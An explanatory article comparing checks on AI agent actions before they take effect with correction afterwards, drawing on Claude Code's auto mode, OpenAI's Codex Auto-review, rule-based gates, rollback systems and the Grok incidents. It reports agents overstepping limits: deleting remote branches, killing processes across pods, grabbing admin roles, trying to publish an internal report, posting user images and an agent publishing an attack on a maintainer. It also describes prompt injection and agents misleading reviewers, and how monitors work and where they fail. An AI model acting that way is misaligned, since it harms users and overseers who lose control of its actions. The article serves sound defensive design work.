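# Checking AI actions before they take effect or correcting them afterwards

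## What checking before or after an action involves

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it do things such as run code, call other software or send messages. This is the working definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but the field has not settled on one. An action is anything such a system does that changes the world outside it, such as publishing a post, sending an email, making a payment or running a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system).

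Until recently, most of these actions went through a person. A chatbot drafted an email, and its user read the draft, checked the address and pressed Send. An agent can send the email itself, so someone has to decide whether to check the action before or after it takes effect. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. After-the-fact correction means finding a harmful action once it has taken effect, then removing it, reversing it or repairing the damage. For published content, this is usually called a takedown.

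### One email, stage by stage

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a design for software that runs agents' actions, uses a recurring example in which a user asks an assistant to send an important email to the boss, and the assistant instead sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. People make this mistake too. The law firm Pinsent Masons traced 10% of the cyber incidents it handled in 2024 to misdirected communications, such as emails to the wrong recipient.

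An action begins as a proposal. To send an email, for example, the assistant produces a request to the email tool with a recipient, a subject and a body, and nothing has been sent yet. A mistake may already have happened by this point. The assistant may have searched a database or browsed the web first, and Patil and colleagues point out that the user sees none of those steps. If the assistant picked the wrong Maria from the address book, the draft will still look correct.

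The action then reaches the gate, if there is one. The gate might be a permission prompt asking the user to approve this one email, a fixed rule against sending attachments outside the company, or an automated reviewer, which is a separate model that allows or blocks what the agent proposes. A block doesn't have to end the task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent receives a reason with the refusal and usually finds another way to proceed, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

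Some precautions don't require anyone to judge a particular email, because the user takes them before it exists. The user can reduce the agent's blast radius, which is how much damage an action could do if it went wrong. For instance, Patil and colleagues suggest letting an assistant read mail but not send it. The user can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can affect.

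Gmail's Undo button looks like a way to correct a sent email, but it works as a brief check before the email takes effect. Gmail holds the message for five seconds after the user presses Send, and shows the button during that time. Gmail's settings call this the "Send cancellation period", and *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023) explains how to lengthen it. Once the period ends, there is no other way to recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

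Once an action has taken effect, someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. If an AI sends a mistaken email, the user might find it in the sent folder, or the recipient might write back, puzzled. The time between an action taking effect and its correction is the exposure window, and it can be long. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that agents in its research environment had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, using unlisted links, without the company's knowledge. Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) reports that the agents did this before OpenAI tightened its security in August, and that some images were still being removed on September 25. The exposure window for those images was at least three weeks, and OpenAI needed the hosting companies' help to remove them.

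How much a correction can achieve depends on the action. An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense. The harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) starts at 0 for a fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and irreversible damage to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code, scores 10.

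An email that a stranger has read is not reversible in this sense. The sender has to take a compensating action instead, which is a second action that repairs an effect that can't be erased. It might be an apology, a refund, or a new password if the email revealed the old one. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner describes a misdirected email that took a staff member effort to resolve because the recipient had already opened it. Some harm may remain even after a compensating action, because a recipient who deletes the email still knows what it said, and the sender usually has only the recipient's word that the copy is gone.

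A gate checks an action after it is proposed but before it takes effect, so whoever operates the gate has to predict what the action will do. Correction happens after the action has taken effect, which Patil and colleagues consider an advantage because they think people judge results more easily than proposals. But correction only works if somebody finds the harm while at least some of it can still be fixed.

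### How often a check is wrong

A check can go wrong in two ways. Its miss rate, which engineers usually call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that it lets through. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. For example, a gate that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but a false-block rate of 100%.

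A gate's usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful, as well as on its miss rate and false-block rate. Suppose an assistant proposes 10,000 emails and 20 of them have the wrong recipient, a base rate of 0.2%. A gate with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% stops 18 of the 20, but it also stops about 100 of the 9,980 good ones. Only about 15% of the blocked emails had the wrong recipient, so anyone who reviews the blocks will spend most of the time releasing good mail. If the same gate checks 10,000 emails from an account that a scammer has hijacked, and half of them are harmful, it stops 4,500 bad emails and 50 good ones, so nearly every block is correct.

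Searching for harm afterwards also misses some cases and raises false alarms. These false alarms often do less harm than those raised beforehand, because the good email has already arrived and only the reviewer's time is wasted. They can do more harm if the reviewer acts on them, for example by taking down a harmless post.

### Posting, coding and other tool use

AI systems act in settings that differ in speed, audience and how easily their actions can be reversed. Bots that post publicly are the most exposed, because anyone may read their posts as soon as they appear. One example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers users' questions on the social network X. Burke (2025) reports in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that some of Grok's answers in July 2025 were antisemitic and praised Hitler, and that xAI set about removing them after complaints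 from users and the Anti-Defamation League. Deleting a post is quick, but it doesn't affect people who have already read it or saved a copy.

A coding agent mostly works for one person. For example, a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and it edits some files, runs the tests and edits again. Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns, from the start of work until it stops, last under about 45 seconds. Most of the edits are easy to reverse because programmers use version control, software that keeps the earlier states of a project.

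An agent that can run shell commands may take steps that are meant to help its user but go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic calls these overeager actions. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel lines of work on the same code, from a remote copy of the project.

Other tool use covers bookings, payments, customer service and changes to records, as well as the email assistant. An email reaches its recipient within seconds, though the sender can often wait a little before sending it. Often only one outsider sees the result, and whether a mistake can be corrected depends largely on them. A hotel may cancel a booking for a fee, but once a stranger has read a salary list, the disclosure cannot be undone.

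Coding dominates the evidence on agents so far. It made up nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool) in a sample of almost a million that Anthropic drew from its customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% of the actions, or around 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is uncertain because a Claude model classified the calls and saw each one in isolation. Long coding sessions, with their many small edits, also weigh heavily in the sample and probably lower the share of irreversible actions.

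An agent can also move from a setting with a gate to one the gate does not cover. In early 2026 an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular plotting library for Python, and a volunteer maintainer turned it down. This gate stopped the code change but did not cover blog posts, and the agent then wrote and published one attacking the maintainer's character. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is the maintainer's account of the incident.

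### The same choice in online moderation

People who run websites faced this choice long before there were AI agents. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015), an article on how online communities govern themselves, distinguishes two ways to moderate. Moderators act ex ante, or beforehand, when they use their control over the site to allow some actions and prohibit others, and ex post, or afterwards, when they punish offenders and "set right that which has gone wrong".

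Moderators who check material before publication can apply the same rules to everything, but readers have to wait. Moderators who act afterwards can focus on the places that need attention, but leaving unwanted material up for long can be dangerous. Grimmelmann describes a 2005 experiment in which the *Los Angeles Times* let any reader edit an editorial on the Iraq War. The site had few useful defenses against vandals, who filled it with pornography, and the newspaper shut it down in less than 48 hours.

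Punishment works less well on AI agents than on people. A person banned from a forum for a week may behave better afterwards. To change an agent's behaviour, the developer has to retrain the model, change its instructions or add a rule, so the response to a past mistake is often a new check before the agent acts. In response to the Grok affair, for example, xAI announced alongside the takedowns that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, Burke reports.

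Grimmelmann also treats the timing of a check as independent of who makes it. Both people and software can check before or after. The same holds for AI actions, where the software may be a fixed rule or another model.

| Who checks | Before the action takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A developer answers a permission prompt in Claude Code | YouTube employees review videos that viewers have flagged, an example from Grimmelmann |
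| A fixed rule | Claude Code lets tools on a fixed list of harmless ones run, and other actions face further checks | In the design by Patil and colleagues, software restores the starting state if any step of a task fails |
| A model | An automated reviewer blocks a risky shell command | At Anthropic, a model grades past sessions for the harm they did |

The choice of a human or automated checker affects both the cost of checking and how it can fail. Grimmelmann observes that software takes more work to set up than a human moderator and then costs far less per decision, but can fail all at once. Automated reviewers are meant to approximate human judgment at a cost closer to that of software. Since August 2026, an automated reviewer has replaced permission prompts by default in new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans.

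### Which check should carry the weight

Most real systems check at both points. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* that most online communities that moderate before publication also do some moderation afterwards. They studied a system used in several language editions of Wikipedia, where edits by newcomers and people without accounts wait for approval before the public sees them. Edits by trusted users appear at once, and editors can return any article to an earlier version.

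In Claude Code, whether an action is checked beforehand depends on its type. According to Anthropic, edits inside the project folder go through without review because the developer can inspect them later in version control, while shell commands go to an automated reviewer if no simpler rule has settled them. Cursor, another coding tool, also uses a model to review only a small share of actions, because lists of permitted commands and sandboxing already cover many of the rest.

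The dispute is about which kind of check to rely on most. Some people would rely mainly on checks beforehand and have agents wait for them. Others would let agents act and concentrate on finding and repairing what goes wrong. A third position is to decide case by case, according to how reversible an action is and how much is at stake.

These positions differ on five points: how often checks fail, how late people catch the harm that gets through, what they can undo, what is lost by waiting, and how people and AI agents evade each kind of check.

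## The case for checking before an action takes effect

People who would rely mainly on checking actions before they take effect argue first that some harm can't be undone. According to Anthropic, Claude Code once failed to upload a report to an internal drive at the company and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. If the report had been published, deleting it from the site would not have removed any copies already made.

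Some errors also give no sign that anything has gone wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls these silent failures. The action appears to succeed but has the wrong effect, and the agent bases its next steps on the result. Software that automatically restores the earlier state after an error doesn't help, because it never receives an error signal.

A gate sometimes blocks harmless actions, but its defenders think most of these mistakes do little harm. A blocked agent can usually find another way to proceed, so Anthropic describes the loss from a false block as "a single retry". Suppose a harmful action causes a loss of H, a wrong block causes a loss of R, and the chance that an action is harmful is p. Blocking has the smaller expected loss whenever p × H is greater than (1 − p) × R. If a retry takes one minute and a bad deletion takes 1,000 minutes to repair, blocking is better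 once the chance of harm exceeds about one in a thousand.

That is a strong argument for stopping actions on slight suspicion, but only when the possible harm is large compared with the trouble of retrying, and the retry is quick. A small edit that the user can reverse with one command doesn't meet the first condition. Retries are usually quick when a model does the checking, but often slow when the agent has to wait for a person.

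### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's automated reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode, which Anthropic built because users were approving nearly every permission prompt and some had turned the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, auto mode is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager. It may misjudge how much its action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. An attacker may have hijacked it through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. A gate blocks the action in all four cases, but Anthropic tuned its own gate for overeagerness and honest mistakes because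 it had real examples of both from internal testing.

One of those examples was the deletion of remote branches described earlier. The user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete the branches whose names matched a pattern. Auto mode would now handle that command as follows.

Auto mode first sorts the action into one of three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has permitted with a rule.
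2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside software and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The first tier has an exception for broad rules, which auto mode suspends until the user leaves the mode. For example, a user tired of prompts may have written a rule that allows every command beginning with "python". A Python script can do almost anything, so this rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular test command, stay in force.

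The branch deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer, which works in two stages. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the model flags an action, it receives the same material again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The system can reuse most of its computation from the first stage because only that instruction changes.

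This arrangement uses reasoning only on doubtful cases. In Anthropic's tests at launch, the second stage cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through some harmful actions that the first stage would have stopped.

The reviewer's instructions are to check the action against the block rules, then look for an exception, and then determine whether the user authorized the action. Auto mode blocks the command to delete remote branches because the deletion is destructive and hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

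Anthropic divides the block rules into hard and soft ones, depending on whether the user can authorize the action. A hard rule applies whatever the user says. The built-in hard rule blocks sending data such as code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A soft rule blocks destructive actions that the user might want, such as a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared copy of the code. The user can lift a soft block by naming the exact action, as in "force-push this branch". A general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough.

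Users can also restrict the agent's actions in conversation. If a developer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployments until the developer lifts the restriction. Anthropic specifies that the agent's belief that the condition has been met doesn't count. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a fixed rule.

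### Why the reviewer doesn't hear the agent's explanation

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's comments or tool results. This may seem odd, since a person judging a strange command would probably start by asking what it was for.

Anthropic withholds the agent's comments from the reviewer because an agent can persuade a reviewer to make a bad decision. It might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the files definitely belonged to it. An overeager agent can mislead a reviewer without lying, since it may well believe its own explanation. The explanation will also sound reasonable because it comes from real work on the user's problem.

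Withholding tool results from the reviewer mainly defends against prompt injection. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent might obey. The reviewer never reads the file, so the instruction can't influence it. It sees only that the agent is trying to send passwords to an outside address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to refuse. A separate check scans incoming files and web pages for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

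The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so it lacks some useful information. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic tested other arrangements before accepting this drawback. Adding the agent's comments and the tool results made the reviewer worse at judging overeager actions. Showing it only the actions gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

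The reviewer now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file in which developers keep standing instructions for a project. According to Anthropic, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

Authorization is also harder to judge when one agent hands part of a task to another, because the first agent's instructions look like a user's to a reviewer watching only the second agent. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. It then reviews the second agent's actions as they happen and that agent's whole record at the end.

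### What happens after a block

The reason given for a block usually just names the rule the agent broke. The agent also receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. In the branch example, it could delete only the local branches or ask the user which ones to remove. After repeated blocks, auto mode pauses and returns to permission prompts. The user can also review recently blocked actions and approve one for another try.

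When the reviewer returns no verdict, perhaps because a connection failed, Claude Code denies the action. This is consistent with the argument that retrying an action takes little effort.

Anthropic describes two more cases inside the company in which Claude took an ordinary task much too far and auto mode stopped it. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

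These cases show why a company would want a gate. But they are successes that Anthropic selected, so they don't show how often the gate fails. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI chose to check actions at a different point. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, where by default it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It has to ask before doing anything more, such as downloading something from the internet. A person used to answer these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting that has a second Codex agent answer them instead.

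The main reason given for using a second agent is that developers optimize the first to finish the user's task, which gives it an incentive to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The second agent only has to decide whether the action should cross the boundary.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

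Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for all 720 requests, while Auto-review did so for only 3. Most of the requests were mundane, such as fetching a web page or running a simple script, so the reviewer's 99% approval rate doesn't necessarily mean it was rubber-stamping. The snapshot doesn't show whether the reviewer was right, because it doesn't count how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the 7 denied ones were fine. Trębacz and colleagues call it illustrative and caution that the proportions depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

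The sandbox in this design limits the damage that 93% of the actions could do, so no one has to judge them, and the reviewer handles the rest. OpenAI's documentation advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to cover their common safe tasks, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

A sandbox limits where damage can occur, but it can still contain plenty worth protecting. If Codex deletes a day's unsaved work from the folder it is allowed to edit, Auto-review doesn't check the command because it stays within the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, the same deletion would normally go to the reviewer because it is a shell command. This wider coverage means that auto mode also reviews many commands that would have been harmless.

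The two companies also disagree about what information a reviewer should receive. OpenAI's reviewer sees the results of the agent's tools and the updates that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill gaps. It can thus find out where "job abc123" came from, but it is also exposed to the agent's account of events and to whatever an attacker has planted in a file. Anthropic found that such material made its own reviewer worse, which counts against OpenAI's choice, though the finding may not apply to a different model with different instructions.

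The designs handle denials in much the same way. Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It has to find a safer alternative or stop and ask. A user who disagrees can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Errors that raise no alarm

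Both of these gates depend on a model's judgment. Althoubi tests a simpler gate made of fixed rules, which needs no model and always gives the same answer for the same input. The study also measures silent failure, which is difficult in ordinary use because nobody can be certain what the right outcome would have been.

Althoubi's solution is to fix the correct effect of each action, called the target, before anything runs. Each trial then ends in one of three ways:

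- **Success:** the action has the effect that it should.
- **Clean failure:** the gate refuses the action, or the action doesn't go through. The agent finds out and can try again.
- **Silent failure:** the action takes effect, the effect differs from the target, and no error appears.

The first experiment used 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a collection of examples that people maintain. Althoubi produced the rest by damaging commands in four ways, with 1,986 of each: naming a program that doesn't exist, breaking the syntax, adding a long option that the program doesn't have, or adding a short one. (Options modify what a command does. Long ones usually begin with two dashes and short ones with one.)

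The gate had the shell parse the command without running it, looked up whether the program was installed, and compared each option with a list taken from the program's help pages. Together, these checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, with a false-block rate of 10%. A check typically took about 2.5 milliseconds once the gate had built its list of options.

The syntax and program checks caught every syntax and program error and never blocked a valid command. All 198 wrong blocks came from the option check, when the gate failed to find a valid option in the help pages.

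Althoubi gives the example of `grep -rn --colour pat`, a command that searches files for the text "pat". It passes two of the checks because grep is installed and the command parses. But the British spelling `--colour` may be missing from the options the gate extracted from the help pages, and a strict gate would then block a valid command. Althoubi would prefer a gate that lets the command through when it can't determine whether an option is valid.

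The versions in the experiment only partly follow this advice. One abstains on options with a single dash and several letters, such as `-rn`, which could be one option or two run together. This lowered the false-block rate to 7%. It missed no additional errors, but it couldn't have, because none of the invalid commands contained a bad option of that form. This version would still reject `--colour`. Another version blocks only bad syntax and missing programs and warns about doubtful options, so the grep command would run.

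The 95.8% figure is weaker support for gates than it appears, because four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, while all 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If 1% of 10,000 commands were invalid, a gate with the same error rates would stop about 96 bad commands and 990 good ones. Many of the bad commands would have done no harm even without a gate, because a shell that can't find a program returns an error and changes nothing. Althoubi notes that a command with an invented option might do something subtly different from what the agent intended, but doesn't measure how often that happens.

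The experiment on code edits is much better evidence. An agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. Before the edit takes effect, someone adds a line near the top of the file. Every line below it moves down by one, so the edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the agent receives a report that the edit succeeded.

Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, wrote them in several formats, and applied them after shifting lines or changing the indentation. The results depended heavily on how each edit identified its place in the file.

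| How the edit finds its place | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, a standard format that quotes the surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |

The remaining trials were clean failures. After a shift of one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even when the file had not changed, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

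When an edit quotes the code it is meant to replace, the gate can check whether that code is in the file. If it isn't, the edit fails and the agent is notified. An edit that gives only a line number can't be checked this way, because line 40 can exist and still be the wrong line. Althoubi therefore advises designing tools so that agents' actions can be checked, and refusing any that can't be.

Althoubi also built a stricter gate for edits. It accepts an exact match if there is only one in the file. Otherwise, it accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next candidate. The gate allowed one silent failure in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for approximate matching. Each retry may take little work, but the agent would need to retry about half of these edits.

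Auto mode lets edits inside the project folder through without review. Version control keeps the old file safe, but somebody still has to notice that the new one is wrong. Althoubi argues that a test can miss the damaged part of a file and that a person can't inspect every action of a fast agent. Althoubi still accepts looser matching where tests or a reviewer will catch a misplaced edit. How often such errors matter in practice is unknown, because Althoubi made them artificially and collected only nine edits from a real model, all of them valid.

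The study assumes an agent that is buggy or mistaken but not malicious. A malicious agent could do damage with a valid command, and so could a well-meaning one. The command that deleted the remote branches would presumably have passed all three checks, because it was a real command with real options. Fixed rules can establish that an action will do what its text specifies, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the user wanted that done.

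### Moving the check on Grok's posts

A bot that posts in public can repeat an error quickly. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of both houses of the US Congress wrote to Elon Musk that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour. Moderators have to find and delete each of these posts, but a filter that recognizes the trope would stop them all before they appear.

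xAI's promise to ban hate speech before Grok posts was a move in this direction. Grok's account published it at about 7 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, 2025, according to PolitiFact. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quote the same statement and also date it to that Tuesday.

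xAI did not say in the statement how the ban would work. It might have installed a filter that checks each reply, which would be a gate. It might instead have changed the bot's instructions, which would make hateful replies less likely but would not block any that still occurred. PolitiFact asked xAI what steps it was taking and received no answer.

xAI's fuller explanation, later that week, concerned the instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering. When users wrote something hateful, Grok followed their lead. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and began publishing the bot's new instructions. Engadget's account mentions no filter on individual posts.

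xAI paused Grok 16 hours after the faulty update went live. This was the only gate that clearly operated that day, and it was much cruder. NPR observed that Grok stopped answering in text and produced only images, then stopped producing images too. The pause blocked all replies, harmful and harmless, so it could only be temporary.

The members of Congress asked what tests xAI ran before releasing an update, and whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism. Such a test could have caught the faulty instructions before Grok used them in any reply, and it would have delayed one software release instead of every post.

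Whatever xAI changed in July did not keep such material off X permanently. *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports that Grok published posts in French in November 2025 that questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualized pictures of women and children, X announced another restriction that applies before anything appears. DW reports that it prevents the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Both this restriction and the earlier ban on hate speech came only after the public had seen the harm.

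## The case for letting agents act and correcting afterwards

People who favor letting agents act first argue that anyone who checks an action beforehand has to judge something that hasn't happened yet. If an agent proposes a database command that gives a discount to every customer who hasn't ordered since March, the person approving it has to read the code and work out which customers it will select. After the command runs, the same person can open the table and see who got the discount. This is Patil and colleagues' main argument, because code is notoriously hard to understand by reading it. They compare the choice to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe. They concede that an audit report is different, since a reader may care more about how the auditors reached their conclusion than about the conclusion itself.

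An agent that doesn't wait for approval can also keep working while its user does something else. Frequent interruptions may not make people safer, because users find ways to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Other users switch to a mode where the sandbox blocks nothing.

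A later reviewer can also see how an agent's steps fit together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads application logs that contain an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), summarizes the failures, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the summary draws on the logs, so the message may reveal the key to everyone in the channel. A gate that checks only the message can miss this, especially if the summary has changed the form of the key, but a reviewer with the whole record can trace the message back to the logs.

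### GoEx and judging the result

GoEx was probably the first paper to set out this position fully for agents built on language models. Patil and colleagues propose post-facto validation, in which the agent acts and a person then judges the outcome instead of the plan. This is only sensible if the user can tolerate a bad outcome, so GoEx lets the user undo actions where possible. When an action can't be undone, it relies on damage confinement, which limits in advance how much harm the agent could do.

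GoEx can undo an action by pairing it with another that reverses it, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has posted. The pairing has to be exact, because a command to delete Slack messages also needs to specify how many. Developers can supply these pairs or have a language model write them. A model may get a pair wrong, so GoEx records whether each reversal worked and checks the record next time, with the aim of letting the model "be wrong at most once".

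For files and databases, GoEx can test an action and its reversal before relying on them. It copies the folder into an isolated environment, or has the model create a tiny version of the database there. It then runs the action and its reversal and checks whether the original state is restored.

The alternative to having a model work out how to reverse an action is to keep the earlier version. GoEx can hold a database change open until the user commits it, which makes it permanent, or rolls it back. For files, it uses Git, a version control system. This is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model getting the reversal right. But other people may have to wait while a database change is open, and old versions take up space.

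Saving a version after every action would use a lot of resources, so Patil and colleagues propose grouping related actions and saving one checkpoint for the group. A user can also ask for a task to be atomic, meaning that either every step succeeds or the software restores the starting state. If an agent is moving 100 files as an atomic task and fails on the sixtieth, the software moves the first 59 back.

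None of this would help in the email example, where the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. GoEx could undo the deletion of an email by saving a local copy first, but it can't recall a sent one, so it has to fall back on damage confinement. Before the assistant acts, GoEx checks which service the user's request mentions and releases only the credentials for that service. An assistant told to send an email therefore can't reach the user's bank account. It can still send the email to the wrong person, because the user authorized it to send email. Removing that permission would prevent the mistake, but then the assistant couldn't do the task.

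Patil and colleagues also suggest that online services offer a dry run, which shows what an action would produce without carrying it out. The user would still be checking the action before it takes effect, but would judge the expected result instead of code. A dry run might have shown the user the wrong name in the recipient field.

The claim that people judge results better than proposals is plausible, but Patil and colleagues describe a design and don't test it on users.

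### How snapshots, transactions and compensating actions work

Researchers have since built systems that aim to make undo more reliable, mostly with techniques from databases and operating systems. The simplest technique is a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state that software can restore later.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes snapshots of the sandbox in which an agent works, including its files and running programs. To avoid the delay of copying everything each time, the software saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. It can do much of this while the agent is waiting for its language model to respond. It added 1% to the time for a set of system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots, and less than 3% for a set of software configuration tasks, compared with 59%. With so little added time, an agent can save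 its state after every tool call.

But a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include anything outside it. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report on its changes. If the user restores only the sandbox, the report disappears but the database keeps the changes.

Planarian therefore sends the agent's requests to remote services through a proxy, a program that sits between the two. When the agent changes a database, the proxy saves the old values and records which rows changed. From that information it creates a compensating action, which restores the old values and deletes any rows the agent added. (Engineers also use the term for repairs that aren't exact reversals, such as refunds.) To return to an earlier point, Planarian restores the sandbox and runs the compensating actions from newest to oldest, because later changes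 can depend on earlier ones. If the agent created a customer record and then added an order to it, Planarian has to delete the order first.

The agent's context also has to reflect a rollback, or the agent may look for files that no longer exist. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has learned from what it has done to the world. Software can always erase what the agent has learned by cutting text from its context, but it can undo only some actions. Planarian keeps the context and adds a note about the rollback, so that the agent has a record of what failed. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context along with the environment and keeps lessons from earlier attempts in a separate memory.

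Being able to undo actions may also make agents better at their work, because they can try something, see that it fails and go back. In a test on the game *Mario*, an agent that could use Planarian to return to saved states scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. Only part of this gain came from going back. Guo and colleagues found that taking snapshots without using them also raised the score, perhaps because it changed the game's timing. In two other games, the agent with Planarian scored 1.4 times as much as the one without it.

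A transaction groups several steps so that they succeed or fail together. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents as one whose steps become final only if they meet the task's conditions and break no rule that must always hold. Otherwise, the software rolls them back or compensates for them.

Transactions are harder when a task involves several companies, because no single database controls all the steps. In 1987, database researchers proposed a method for long tasks called the saga, which gives each step a compensating action and runs these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent systems that apply such ideas to agents. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow. STRATUS keeps a list of what its agents have done, and a separate undo agent reverses the steps if a measure of the system's condition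 gets worse.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) show in *Atomix* how a transaction might handle a holiday booking. An agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations go through at once because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It queues the email and tells the agent it has done so, and the agent carries on. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email.

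Atomix corrects the reservations afterwards but gates the email. Planarian also has a gate, rejecting any remote request it can't make reversible. Its prototype supports only database commands. These systems let agents act freely within limits set beforehand.

Correction also takes preparation, because the information needed to reverse an action may be gone once the agent has acted. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Some of those 27 can only correct the agent's own stored facts, so fewer can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

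### Reviewing several steps together

Chen and colleagues tested whether existing defenses miss harm that is spread over several steps. They created 45 tasks in which an unprotected agent did something harmful, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. They then tested stand-ins for nine kinds of defense, including sandboxes and filters on outgoing text, against five risks each. The stand-ins stopped the harm in 14 cases, missed it in 26, and in the other 5 detected it only after the action had taken effect.

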